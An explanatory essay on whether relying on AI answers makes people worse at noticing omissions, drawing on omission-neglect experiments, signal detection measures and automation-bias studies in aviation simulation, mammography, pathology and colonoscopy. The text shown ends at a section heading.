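# Does relying on AI answers make people worse at noticing what is missing?

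## What does it mean to notice that something is missing?

An AI answer can fail its reader by stating something false or by leaving out a fact the reader needed. In a well-known example of the first failure, lawyers have copied court cases invented by chatbots into their filings. Omissions are harder to see, which raises the question of whether people who rely on AI answers notice them, and whether long reliance weakens their ability to do so.

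Suppose a woman takes ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. Her doctor has suggested sertraline, an antidepressant, and she asks a chatbot what to expect, mentioning the ibuprofen. She reads that the drug needs several weeks to work, that nausea is common at first and usually fades, and that she should not stop taking it suddenly. All of this is true, but the reply omits that taking an SSRI (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor) such as sertraline with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut.

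An AI reply can also falsely deny the same danger. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), which catalogues errors by large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), includes a case in which the AI wrote that there were "no major interactions" between the SSRIs it proposed and the patient's ibuprofen. That sentence is dangerous, but a reader can look it up or ask a pharmacist whether it is right. If the reply doesn't mention interactions at all, she has nothing to check unless she already suspects that the two drugs might clash, and that suspicion has to come from somewhere else, such as a leaflet or a half-remembered warning.

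### Why a gap is hard to inspect

Researchers in medicine and law have made similar arguments that omissions are harder to detect than errors. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* that contradiction can expose a factual error, whereas an omission is "invisible to the patient", who gets no hint to look elsewhere. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that check clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They suspect that these systems fail on omissions because a missing fact leaves no text to point at. Williams (2026) makes the strongest claim, in *From Process to Evidence*. A lawyer can check a cited case against a legal database, but Williams argues that the lawyer has to redo the research to find a controlling precedent that the draft left out.

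The form of a chatbot's answer probably makes omissions harder to notice. A search engine returns a list of pages that visibly differ, while a chatbot usually returns one response that looks comprehensive. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides the choices about what to leave out. Their argument is about design, and they did not run an experiment on whether readers miss more as a result.

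Williams's version of the argument is a little too strong. A reader who has a short list of things that any answer about a new drug should cover (dose, side effects, interactions, when to call a doctor) can check the answer against it without redoing the research. The list replaces the vague question of whether anything is missing with specific questions that the reader can answer from the text. Some omissions also leave evidence in the text. Fox and colleagues describe a clinical note whose summary cites an examination finding that no longer appears in the examination section, and an alert reader could catch the mismatch from the note alone. But the reader still needs some expectation of what belongs in the text, and the text rarely supplies it.

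A direct test of AI models supports this. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave three models 240 word puzzles, each with a proposed list of acceptable answers, and asked them to repair the lists. When the researchers had added two wrong answers, the models caught 71% to 86% of them. When the researchers had deleted two right answers, the two smaller models recovered only 10% and 15%.

It is less clear whether people show the same lopsidedness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. One reason may be that spotting a false sentence also takes knowledge, since "No major interactions" looks fine to anyone who has no cause to doubt it. So the argument explains what noticing a gap requires, but not how often people do it.

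Readers also draw conclusions from what an answer doesn't mention. The woman with the bad knee may reason that a chatbot would have mentioned an interaction if there were one. The strength of that inference depends on the source's *coverage*, the probability that it mentions a relevant fact if the fact exists. Silence is decent evidence of safety when coverage is close to 1, but weak evidence when it is one half.

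### Omissions in texts and omissions by people

An *omission* here means a relevant item that a text should contain, given its purpose, but does not. The definition covers only such items because every text leaves out nearly everything. The reply also leaves out the color of the sertraline tablet, for example, but that is not an omission in this sense.

Researchers define a complete answer in different ways. Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, compared answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot about 50 common medicines with the patient information on a drug website, and scored them 76.7% complete on average. DeLucia and colleagues instead call an answer incomplete when the missing information could lead a patient to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. By that test, an answer can leave out a tablet's color but not a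 drug's bleeding risk. The harm standard fits the title question better, but it depends on judgments of importance, which can be unreliable. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details without written rules, the models agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate run, a different pair of models using a written rubric reached a kappa of 0.66.

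By that standard, omissions are a large part of the danger in AI medical advice. The benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests AI recommendations on cases in which one physician writes to another for advice, and it counts harm from omissions as well as from wrong advice. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the benchmark's results showed that up to 24.6% of cases drew recommendations with potential for severe harm, and that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. These figures do not show whether a physician reading the advice would have noticed what was missing.

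In research on automation, an *omission error* is a person's failure to notice a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. Skitka defines the term this way in *Automation*, a report for NASA on simulated flight tasks, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use it for a person's failure to act because no alert came. This is different from an omission in a text, and either can occur without the other. Suppose an AI tool checks a contract that contains a wrong date, reports no problems, and the client signs. The client has made an omission error, although the contract omits nothing. If the woman's pharmacist reads the chatbot's reply and at once asks about the ibuprofen, the reply has an omission but nobody has made an omission error. The literature uses "errors of omission" for both, with Williams applying the phrase to gaps in the AI's draft and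 Kahn and colleagues applying it to lapses by the human.

A *commission error* is accepting or acting on something wrong that the aid or the text contains, as a patient would by trusting "no major interactions". Both kinds of error can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. *Cognitive offloading* means using an external tool, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task requires. It is broader than automation bias and need not be a mistake.

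### Three claims that need different evidence

The title question combines three claims: people miss omissions while using AI, they miss more than they would without it, and they become worse at noticing omissions even after they stop using it. Each claim could be true while the next is false. Psychologists have long known that people overlook missing information in descriptions made by other people, a tendency called omission neglect, so readers of AI answers might miss a great deal but no more than they would without AI. Or they might miss more while using AI, then notice omissions as well as they did before once they stop.

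To test whether people miss omissions while using AI, a researcher can run a *planted-omission test*, removing a known item from a text and recording whether reviewers find the gap. Preparing the text is difficult. Fox and colleagues first looked for complete notes, but their AI auditors found at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript in each of the 98 clinician-written notes they checked. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes against the lists, and only then removed facts. Even then, about a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of AI checkers accepted 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. A researcher who skips these steps can record a "miss" when the reviewer has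 read the fact elsewhere in the note.

Testing whether people miss *more* with AI also requires a comparison group, preferably randomly assigned, that faces the same gaps without the AI. In Skitka's first study, for example, students met the same unflagged events either with or without a monitoring aid. For written answers, researchers also have to decide what "without AI" means. They can isolate the effect of the label by giving both groups the same incomplete text and telling only one that an AI wrote it. Letting the comparison group research the question themselves is closer to the practical choice people face, but their own work may have gaps too. The fair measure is then *remaining omissions*, the gaps left in each group's finished work. In the AI group, these are the gaps that the AI left and the person reviewing its answer did not fill.

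Evidence of decline takes longer to collect. Researchers need to measure *unaided ability*, which is how well a person does the task after AI help is removed, rather than performance with that help. In the cleanest design, they test everyone first, randomly assign people to work with or without AI for some weeks, then take the AI away and test both groups on new texts with planted gaps. The group without AI is needed because people change with practice anyway. The test must also measure whether people notice omissions. Someone who wrote essays with a chatbot and later remembers little of them has lost, or never gained, some knowledge of those essays, but may still be able to see what an essay lacks. Most studies of reliance on AI measure wrong answers or general loss of skill, so they provide only indirect evidence about noticing omissions.

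### More suspicious or more discerning

All three designs need a way to score reviewers. The obvious score is the *catch rate*, the share of real omissions that a reviewer finds, but it is easy to inflate when used alone. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the largest model recovered 37.5% of the deleted answers, far more than the two smaller models. But it also proposed about 5.5 unsupported additions per complete list, compared with just over one for the smaller models. Each unsupported addition is a *false alarm*, a report of an omission where nothing important is missing.

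Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who supervise AI, and so does *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). The idea is that every note gives the reviewer some impression of incompleteness. Notes with omissions give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags a note whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

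d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes about −1.28. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 notes, 20 of which have an omission. The reviewer then receives a warning that AI notes often leave things out and reads 100 comparable notes.

| | Omissions found (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | z(catch rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
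|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 0.00 | −1.28 | 1.28 |
| After the warning | 14 (70%) | 18 (22.5%) | 0.52 | −0.76 | 1.28 |

The catch rate has risen from 50% to 70% after the warning, but d′ has not changed. The reviewer has become more suspicious and lowered the threshold, but is no better at telling a complete note from an incomplete one. If the reviewer had found 14 omissions with only the original 8 false alarms, d′ would have risen to about 1.81.

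After the warning, missed omissions fall from ten to six, while false alarms rise by ten. The added suspicion may still be worthwhile if a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed drug interaction leads to a hospital stay. But it is not the same as improved skill, and it becomes less worthwhile as omissions become rarer and more of the flags fall on complete notes. The estimate of d′ is also rough because there were only 20 omissions. Two more lucky catches before the warning would have raised the earlier d′ to 1.53.

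DeLucia and colleagues gave an AI judge, GPT-5 Mini, worked examples and told it to search actively for missing information. On one set of medical answers, it then caught 84% of the incomplete ones, up from 68%. But its ability to rank incomplete answers below complete ones slipped from 0.66 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a correct flag may be partly luck. Across the study's tests, when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. A reviewer should therefore get credit for a catch only after naming the missing item.

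In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and others had no AI. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present, but neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. AI can therefore also change which mistakes people make while their accuracy looks the same. The study does not show how AI affects the search for omissions, because participants were looking for something present. d′ also rose between the training and test phases in every group, including the one without AI, and researchers measuring decline have to subtract this kind of change with practice.

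## How well do people notice gaps without AI?

Relying on AI can make people worse at noticing what is missing only if they could notice it to begin with. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying the tendency to overlook missing information, called omission neglect, mostly by asking students to judge products from short descriptions.

*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes an early experiment in which participants read either a few favorable facts about a camera or many. Those who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras rated it about equally well whether they had read few facts or many, and with equal confidence, even though the missing facts mattered to them. They gave more cautious ratings only when something made them aware of what the short description lacked.

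### The description sets the standard

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that people often have no firm idea of what matters in a product, so they take their standards from the description. They tested this by having 98 business students read three good things about a car and then divide 100 percentage points among a car's features according to importance. Some students got a list of nine features, and others got only the three in the description. Both lists had a line for "all other attributes".

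Students who saw the long list gave the three described features a total of 34.7 points. Students who saw the short list gave the same features 80.8 points. They put only about 19 points on the "all other attributes" line, but would have needed about 65 to match the long-list group. The short-list group also rated the car more favorably.

The design resembles an older study of fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of their 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate, out of 100 cases of a car failing to start, how many came from each cause. Some saw six causes, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, plus "all other problems". Others saw the same diagram with three of the six causes removed. The second group should have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems",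 but they mostly raised their estimates for the causes that remained. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also describe the shift to "all other problems" as incomplete.

In both experiments, the page had a line for anything not on the list, but that line helped little because a general reminder that other causes exist doesn't bring those causes to mind.

People may also have reasoned sensibly from what they saw. An advertisement usually includes the features that matter, and a diagram of car trouble should include the main causes. Readers who assume this treat the source as having high coverage. Russo and Kolzow tested this kind of explanation by varying how credible the diagram's cover story was. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that it explains their own results, because participants who knew the product well did not favor the described features in the same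 way, even though the ordinary rules of conversation should apply to them too. But experts can draw on their own knowledge, so they have less need to guess what matters from what the seller mentions, which weakens this argument.

### Half the arguments, and no less confidence

People treat one-sided arguments in much the same way. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people in the United States read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another school or stay where it was and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

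The people who had read half the arguments felt just as well informed and as competent to decide as the control group. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against it. People with half the arguments were also slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 in the control group.

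When some of these participants then read the arguments they had missed, their confidence fell to 67. Most kept their original recommendation, but Gehlbach and colleagues report that the overall recommendations became indistinguishable from the control group's. The researchers had expected first impressions to hold more firmly. Participants could apparently use the missing arguments once they had them, but had not noticed beforehand that anything was missing.

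Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge the objection that participants could not have known what the researchers had left out. But participants did have one clue, because an article that gives three advantages of one of two options and none of the other is visibly lopsided. The measure of feeling well informed is also imprecise, because it combines whether the article contained enough information with whether it was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. A short article can deserve high ratings on most of these.

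### Knowing that something is hidden

The economist Benjamin Enke designed an experiment in which participants could not plead ignorance. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, told them exactly how a computer would decide which information to hide, and nobody could begin without correctly answering questions about the procedure. Each round had four steps:

1. The computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The participant's task is to estimate their average.
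2. The participant sees one of the six numbers and guesses whether the average is above or below 100.
3. The computer shows every remaining number that lies on the side of 100 the participant guessed. If there are fewer than three of these, it adds numbers from the other side to make three.
4. The participant estimates the average, and a closer estimate can earn more money.

In one round, the first number was 150, which pointed to a guess of "above 100". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and kept two numbers hidden. It would have shown any number above 100, so each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90. The average of those three possibilities is 70. A participant could therefore ignore the hidden numbers or count each of them as 70:

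Ignoring them: (150 + 110 + 150 + 110) / 4 = 130

Counting them: (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s on the screen, and its median estimate was 110. Participants who had to work out the hidden numbers themselves gave a median estimate of 120.

Few people consistently corrected halfway, although the median of 120 suggests that they did. Across three versions of the experiment, about half of the participants followed a recognizable rule in at least three of their estimates. Of these, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers entirely. The other half were inconsistent from round to round, but on average their estimates also erred toward ignoring the hidden numbers.

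Poor arithmetic explains little of this. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above 100, or only from below it, almost 80% of participants answered correctly. Enke's explanation is that many people never think of the hidden numbers. To test this, Enke made the visible numbers messier but kept the hidden ones equally easy to infer. In both versions, a number hidden after a high first guess had to be 70. When every number above 100 was 130, the median estimate was fully correct. When the numbers above 100 were awkward, such as 104, 128 and 148, participants spent longer on the problem but neglected the hidden numbers more. Working hard on the visible information seems to leave people less attention for what is missing.

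A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer was not showing helped people considerably. Enke gave the hint to one group from the start but not to another. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers, average neglect was 0.30 with the hint and 0.50 without it, and the medians were 0.10 and 0.50. An AI interface could display a similar prompt.

Participants who had first completed six other rounds, with feedback on the true averages, neglected the hidden numbers as much as people without that experience. Disagreement also had little effect. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), an earlier working paper with the same title but separate experiments, describes an experiment in which 96 participants saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same information. Most participants did not change their own estimates at all.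 People who see a conflicting answer learn that someone disagrees with them, but not that the disagreement comes from two numbers they forgot.

*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of similar neglect in a different task, an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes.

Enke's participants had an advantage over most readers because they could tell how many numbers were missing and work out roughly what they were, so a reminder was often enough. The woman asking about sertraline doesn't know whether her answer has a gap. A reminder to consider omissions might make her uneasy, but she wouldn't learn from it that ibuprofen matters.

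### Where expectations come from

People who know a subject can think of things that a reminder leaves out. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues gave each of 171 students one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle. One set covered features such as cornering and frame strength, and the other covered features such as the warranty and weight. The researchers then took the comments away and asked the students to list the most important features to consider in any bicycle. They also tested how much each student knew about bicycles.

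| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | Features listed from the set they read | Features listed from the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

The knowledgeable students listed about as many features from the comments they had read as everyone else did, but they came up with more of the features that the comments had left out. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues suggest that experts often have a mental "checklist" to compare a description against. The top group had only 18 students, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Experts can also miss gaps. The experienced car mechanics in the 1978 fault-tree study also underestimated what the shortened diagram had left out.

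A fuller description of something similar can replace some of this knowledge. In another experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 83 students read about a car's price and three of its good points. Some also read about a second car, with six good points that the first description didn't mention. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who read about only the first car rated it 1.29 on average, while those who read about both rated it 0.66. Only the students who hadn't read about the second car treated the first car's three features as more important than the other six.

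It is less clear that these students noticed a gap. They were not significantly less confident in their rating of the first car or less satisfied with the amount of information about it. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the first car may simply have looked worse beside one with twice as many advantages.

Thinking about the criteria in advance also seems to help. The students who weighed nine car features before rating the car gave it a lower rating and judged the description less sufficient than the students with the short list did. A person's frame of mind has a smaller influence. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people detected omissions more readily when they were thinking in concrete terms or judging something near rather than distant.

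Good moods may also help people notice gaps, but the research on them, like much of the evidence in this section, is indirect. In the first experiment in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), 39 students did a word-association task with either cheerful or neutral words, then read an incomplete description of a pen. The group given cheerful words was less interested in buying the pen, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, which the researchers took as a sign that those students had noticed the missing information. General caution could also explain the lower ratings, but it would lower ratings of fully described products too. In their fourth experiment, the researchers therefore compared full descriptions with partial ones, and found the effect only for the partial ones. That makes general caution a less likely explanation, but it doesn't establish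 that a particular student could have named what was missing.

Most experiments on omission neglect measured ratings, estimates and confidence, without involving AI. They did not count how many planted omissions people could identify in a text. They show that people often fail to adjust for missing information, but not what share of omissions people notice without AI, so they don't give a baseline for comparison with people using AI.

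### How much ability there is to lose

People who notice few gaps without AI have less room to get worse. If people with little knowledge of a subject find one omission in ten before they start using AI, their catch rate can fall by at most ten percentage points. A small study could easily miss a drop that size, and its result would be weak evidence about specialists, whose catch rate starts higher and can fall further. Researchers looking for decline should therefore test people on subjects they know well, or at least measure what each person expects a complete text to contain.

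Beginners face a different risk. If expectations come from knowledge of a subject, a student who learns pharmacology mainly from incomplete answers might never learn to expect an answer to mention drug interactions. The student's ability to notice gaps would then be lower than it could have been, even though it had not declined. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

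Enke's results also suggest that people can know how to account for missing information without thinking to do it. Most people in the groups Enke asked directly could work out what a hidden number would be on average, yet many neglected the hidden numbers in their estimates. The separate group that had the hint from the start neglected them less. People who rely on AI might likewise keep the relevant knowledge but lose the habit of using it. Researchers could check this by taking the AI away and testing people twice, first with no prompt and then with a reminder to look for gaps. If the reminder restores their earlier performance, they have probably lost the habit rather than the knowledge.

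## Do people miss more when an automated aid stays silent?

Psychologists who study automation have tested whether people working with an automated aid miss more of the events it fails to announce than people doing the same task without one. These misses, called omission errors, are different from failing to notice that a text leaves something out, but similar reasoning can lie behind both. A patient who takes a chatbot's silence about drug interactions as a sign of safety is reasoning like a pilot who assumes the engines are fine because no warning has come on.

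### Six events without a warning

In Skitka's first study, each of 80 students flew eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. A gauge in the red returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond.

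Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events on the screen and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the events. Skitka had told these students that the aid could miss things, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41%, while the students without the aid missed 0.18, or 3%.

On six other events, the aid recommended the wrong response. Students made an average of 3.92 commission errors, meaning they followed the recommendation although the map or gauges contradicted it.

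The aid announced 94% of events, but the students' average guess afterward was 81%, so overestimating the aid doesn't explain these mistakes. Lenient scoring probably raised the scores of the students without the aid, since any button press counted as noticing one of the six unannounced events. Those students got only 82% of the 88 ordinary events right. But Skitka applied the same rule to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

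The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right than the other group, but about six fewer of the 12 events where the aid failed. Judging the aid therefore requires both the total, which shows that it improved performance overall, and the results for the six unannounced events, which show that it made people miss things.

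Whether the aid is worth using depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. On these figures, it would stop being worthwhile once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming that people kept using it the same way and that every event mattered equally. The threshold would be much lower if the events it failed to announce were the dangerous ones.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting

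A student who missed a gauge in the red may not have looked at it, or may have seen it and decided that it didn't matter because the aid would have announced a real problem. A reason to check the gauge would help a student who has stopped looking, but one who sees the warning and discounts it needs a reason to believe it.

Skitka tested these explanations with three sets of written scenarios, aimed mainly at commission errors. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and for each one they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. The averages for similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor were −0.01 and 0.04.

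Students showed no overall preference for the computer when both sources were in plain view. Skitka concludes that people in the flight task failed to check their gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

The reactor scenario comes closest to a silent aid. Half of its 61 students read that the gauges showed an overheating core, while the computer had raised no alarm and reported no problem when asked to check again. They leaned toward the gauges (average −0.38), so the missing alarm did not outweigh the visible danger. This may partly reflect a preference for action, because the students whose computer raised an alarm while the gauges read normal leaned toward the computer by almost as much (0.36).

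These results don't fully support Skitka's conclusion. Students reading the scenarios had exact reliability figures and nothing else to do, while students in the flight task had to judge a gauge at a glance while tracking a target. The scenario results are evidence against a general preference for computers, but a student in the flight task could still have been unsure about a gauge and taken the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

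Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. It finds that people become complacent when they do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The flight task fits, because the joystick needed constant attention and the aid gave students a reason to look away from the gauges.

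But Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between the two groups, and students who had moved their attention to the joystick should have tracked better. They didn't find the work easier than the other group did, either. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the events tended to miss more of them (a correlation of 0.44). They may have left the watching to the aid without putting the saved effort to any measurable use. In Skitka's next study, two-person crews made as many omission errors as people working alone.

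### Cancers that the software did not mark

Reading a mammogram resembles judging an AI answer more than watching a gauge does, because recognizing a faint cancer takes expertise. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines an early form of computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer. The program was far cruder than current AI and placed about two marks per case on average.

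Twenty radiologists and other trained readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks and decided which patients to recall for further tests. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately included many that the software missed. When the readers did surprisingly badly, the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without the software.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
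|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. With those removed, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

The two groups may have differed from the start, because the researchers couldn't assign readers to them at random. The readers with the software also did worse on cancers it marked correctly, although that difference could be due to chance. But their group included twelve radiologists and the other only six, so they were not obviously less qualified.

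Some of the drop came because readers were more reluctant to recall patients. Among cases with no marks, readers with the software recalled fewer cancers but also fewer normal cases (6% compared with 12%). Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well they could tell cancers from normal cases, was about 0.75, compared with 1.07 for readers without the software. If the software had only made readers more reluctant to recall unmarked cases, the share of cancers they recalled would have fallen from 46% to about 32%, but it fell to 21%. These estimates are rough because they pool all the readers and cases, but they suggest that readers became both more reluctant to recall patients and worse at telling cancers from normal cases.

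Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The researchers had told readers to study the films before looking at the software's output. If they did, the second explanation becomes more likely, although people may also search less carefully when they know a computer will check the image afterward.

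These readers had good reason to treat an unmarked case as probably normal. All of them had used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included only one or two unmarked cancers and between six and eleven unmarked normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The software was now missing a larger share of cancers, without warning, and some readers didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the share was the same as before.

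Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as reassurance, regardless of how often the system misses things. They have no new data, but they make a useful point about blame. If a doctor misses a tumor that the AI also missed, the record may show only the doctor's mistake, whereas if the doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the record shows what the AI recommended.

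They also argue that requiring doctors to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output offers no protection when the AI stays silent, because doctors then have nothing to respond to. That is true only if the requirement covers only flagged images. A hospital could require an independent judgment on every image before showing any AI result.

Feeling reassured by an aid's silence is sometimes justified. Karraz and Shahin imagine software that detects 95% of lung nodules. If two in every 100 patients have a nodule, only about one in 1,000 patients without an alert has one. A radiologist with limited time can reasonably give those patients' images less attention. Giving them too little is still a mistake, and how much they need depends on how much harm a missed nodule would cause.

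In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the earlier trial, which avoided the problem of different readers because the same 50 people had read 180 cases both with and without the software. The trial had found no significant average effect, but the reanalysis suggested that this average combined gains for some readers with losses for others. Among the 44 less discerning readers, the software raised the catch rate by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked. Among the six most discerning readers, it lowered the catch rate by 14.5 percentage points on the 15 harder cancers.

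The estimate for the best readers is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and the researchers chose the groups after seeing the data. But the pattern makes sense if weaker readers would have missed many of the hard cancers anyway, so their detection rate had less room to fall.

Experience seems to protect people more against wrong advice they can see. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested how readers responded when AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion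 was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Both experiments measured responses to visible mistakes, so they don't show whether experience also protects people when the AI flags nothing.

### What newer medical studies add

Few recent studies isolate the effect of an AI's silence. The closest in pathology is *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025). Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI labeled each slide as normal, one of two grades of precancerous change, or invasive cancer. When it missed a cancer, it still gave the slide a less serious label, so a pathologist who accepted that label made a commission error.

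On average, the pathologists caught 83% of invasive cancers without AI and 89% with it. As in Skitka's study, the aid helped overall but was associated with some new mistakes. The AI missed the cancer on six of the 39 cancer slides. All eight pathologists read those six slides with AI, and they still found the cancer in 29 of the 48 readings. In five of the 19 readings where they missed it, the same pathologist had correctly diagnosed the slide without AI.

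The AI may not have caused all five reversals, since experts often change their minds between readings. In the mammography trial, readers changed about 28% of their decisions between the sessions with and without the software. The pathologists did have some warning, because the tool displayed low confidence for all six slides. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the less experienced pathologists tended to accept even badly wrong labels, while specialists who made mistakes came closer to the right diagnosis.

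Other results show doctors correcting an AI that missed something. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a study of children with brittle bone disease, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. In 52 of those, the AI had missed a fracture. This is good evidence that people can overrule a silent aid, but it doesn't show what share of the AI's misses they catch, because the count leaves out fractures that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed.

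People may even be more skeptical of AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied second readers who reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The doubled odds cover both false alarms and missed cancers, so they don't show how readers respond to misses alone.

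In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on live video. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI reduced the rate of missed adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) by 55% but made no significant difference for sessile serrated lesions, which can also become cancerous. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of everyday practice that found no improvement in adenoma detection. These averages combine growths that the software marked with growths that it didn't. A doctor could find more adenomas overall while searching less carefully wherever no mark appears.

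That would matter because people and AI can miss different things. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) looked at 26 breast cancers that either AI or human screening caught, but not both. The ones AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the ones people missed. A person who keeps looking at unmarked images can catch some of the small cancers that AI misses.

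Some workflows give people no chance to notice what the AI misses. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) tested one in which no eye doctor sees the images that the AI classifies as negative. The workflow caught significantly fewer cases of diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, but not of retinal vein occlusion. Those losses come from the workflow's design and not from automation bias, since nobody could have noticed the missed cases.

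### From a silent alarm to a written answer

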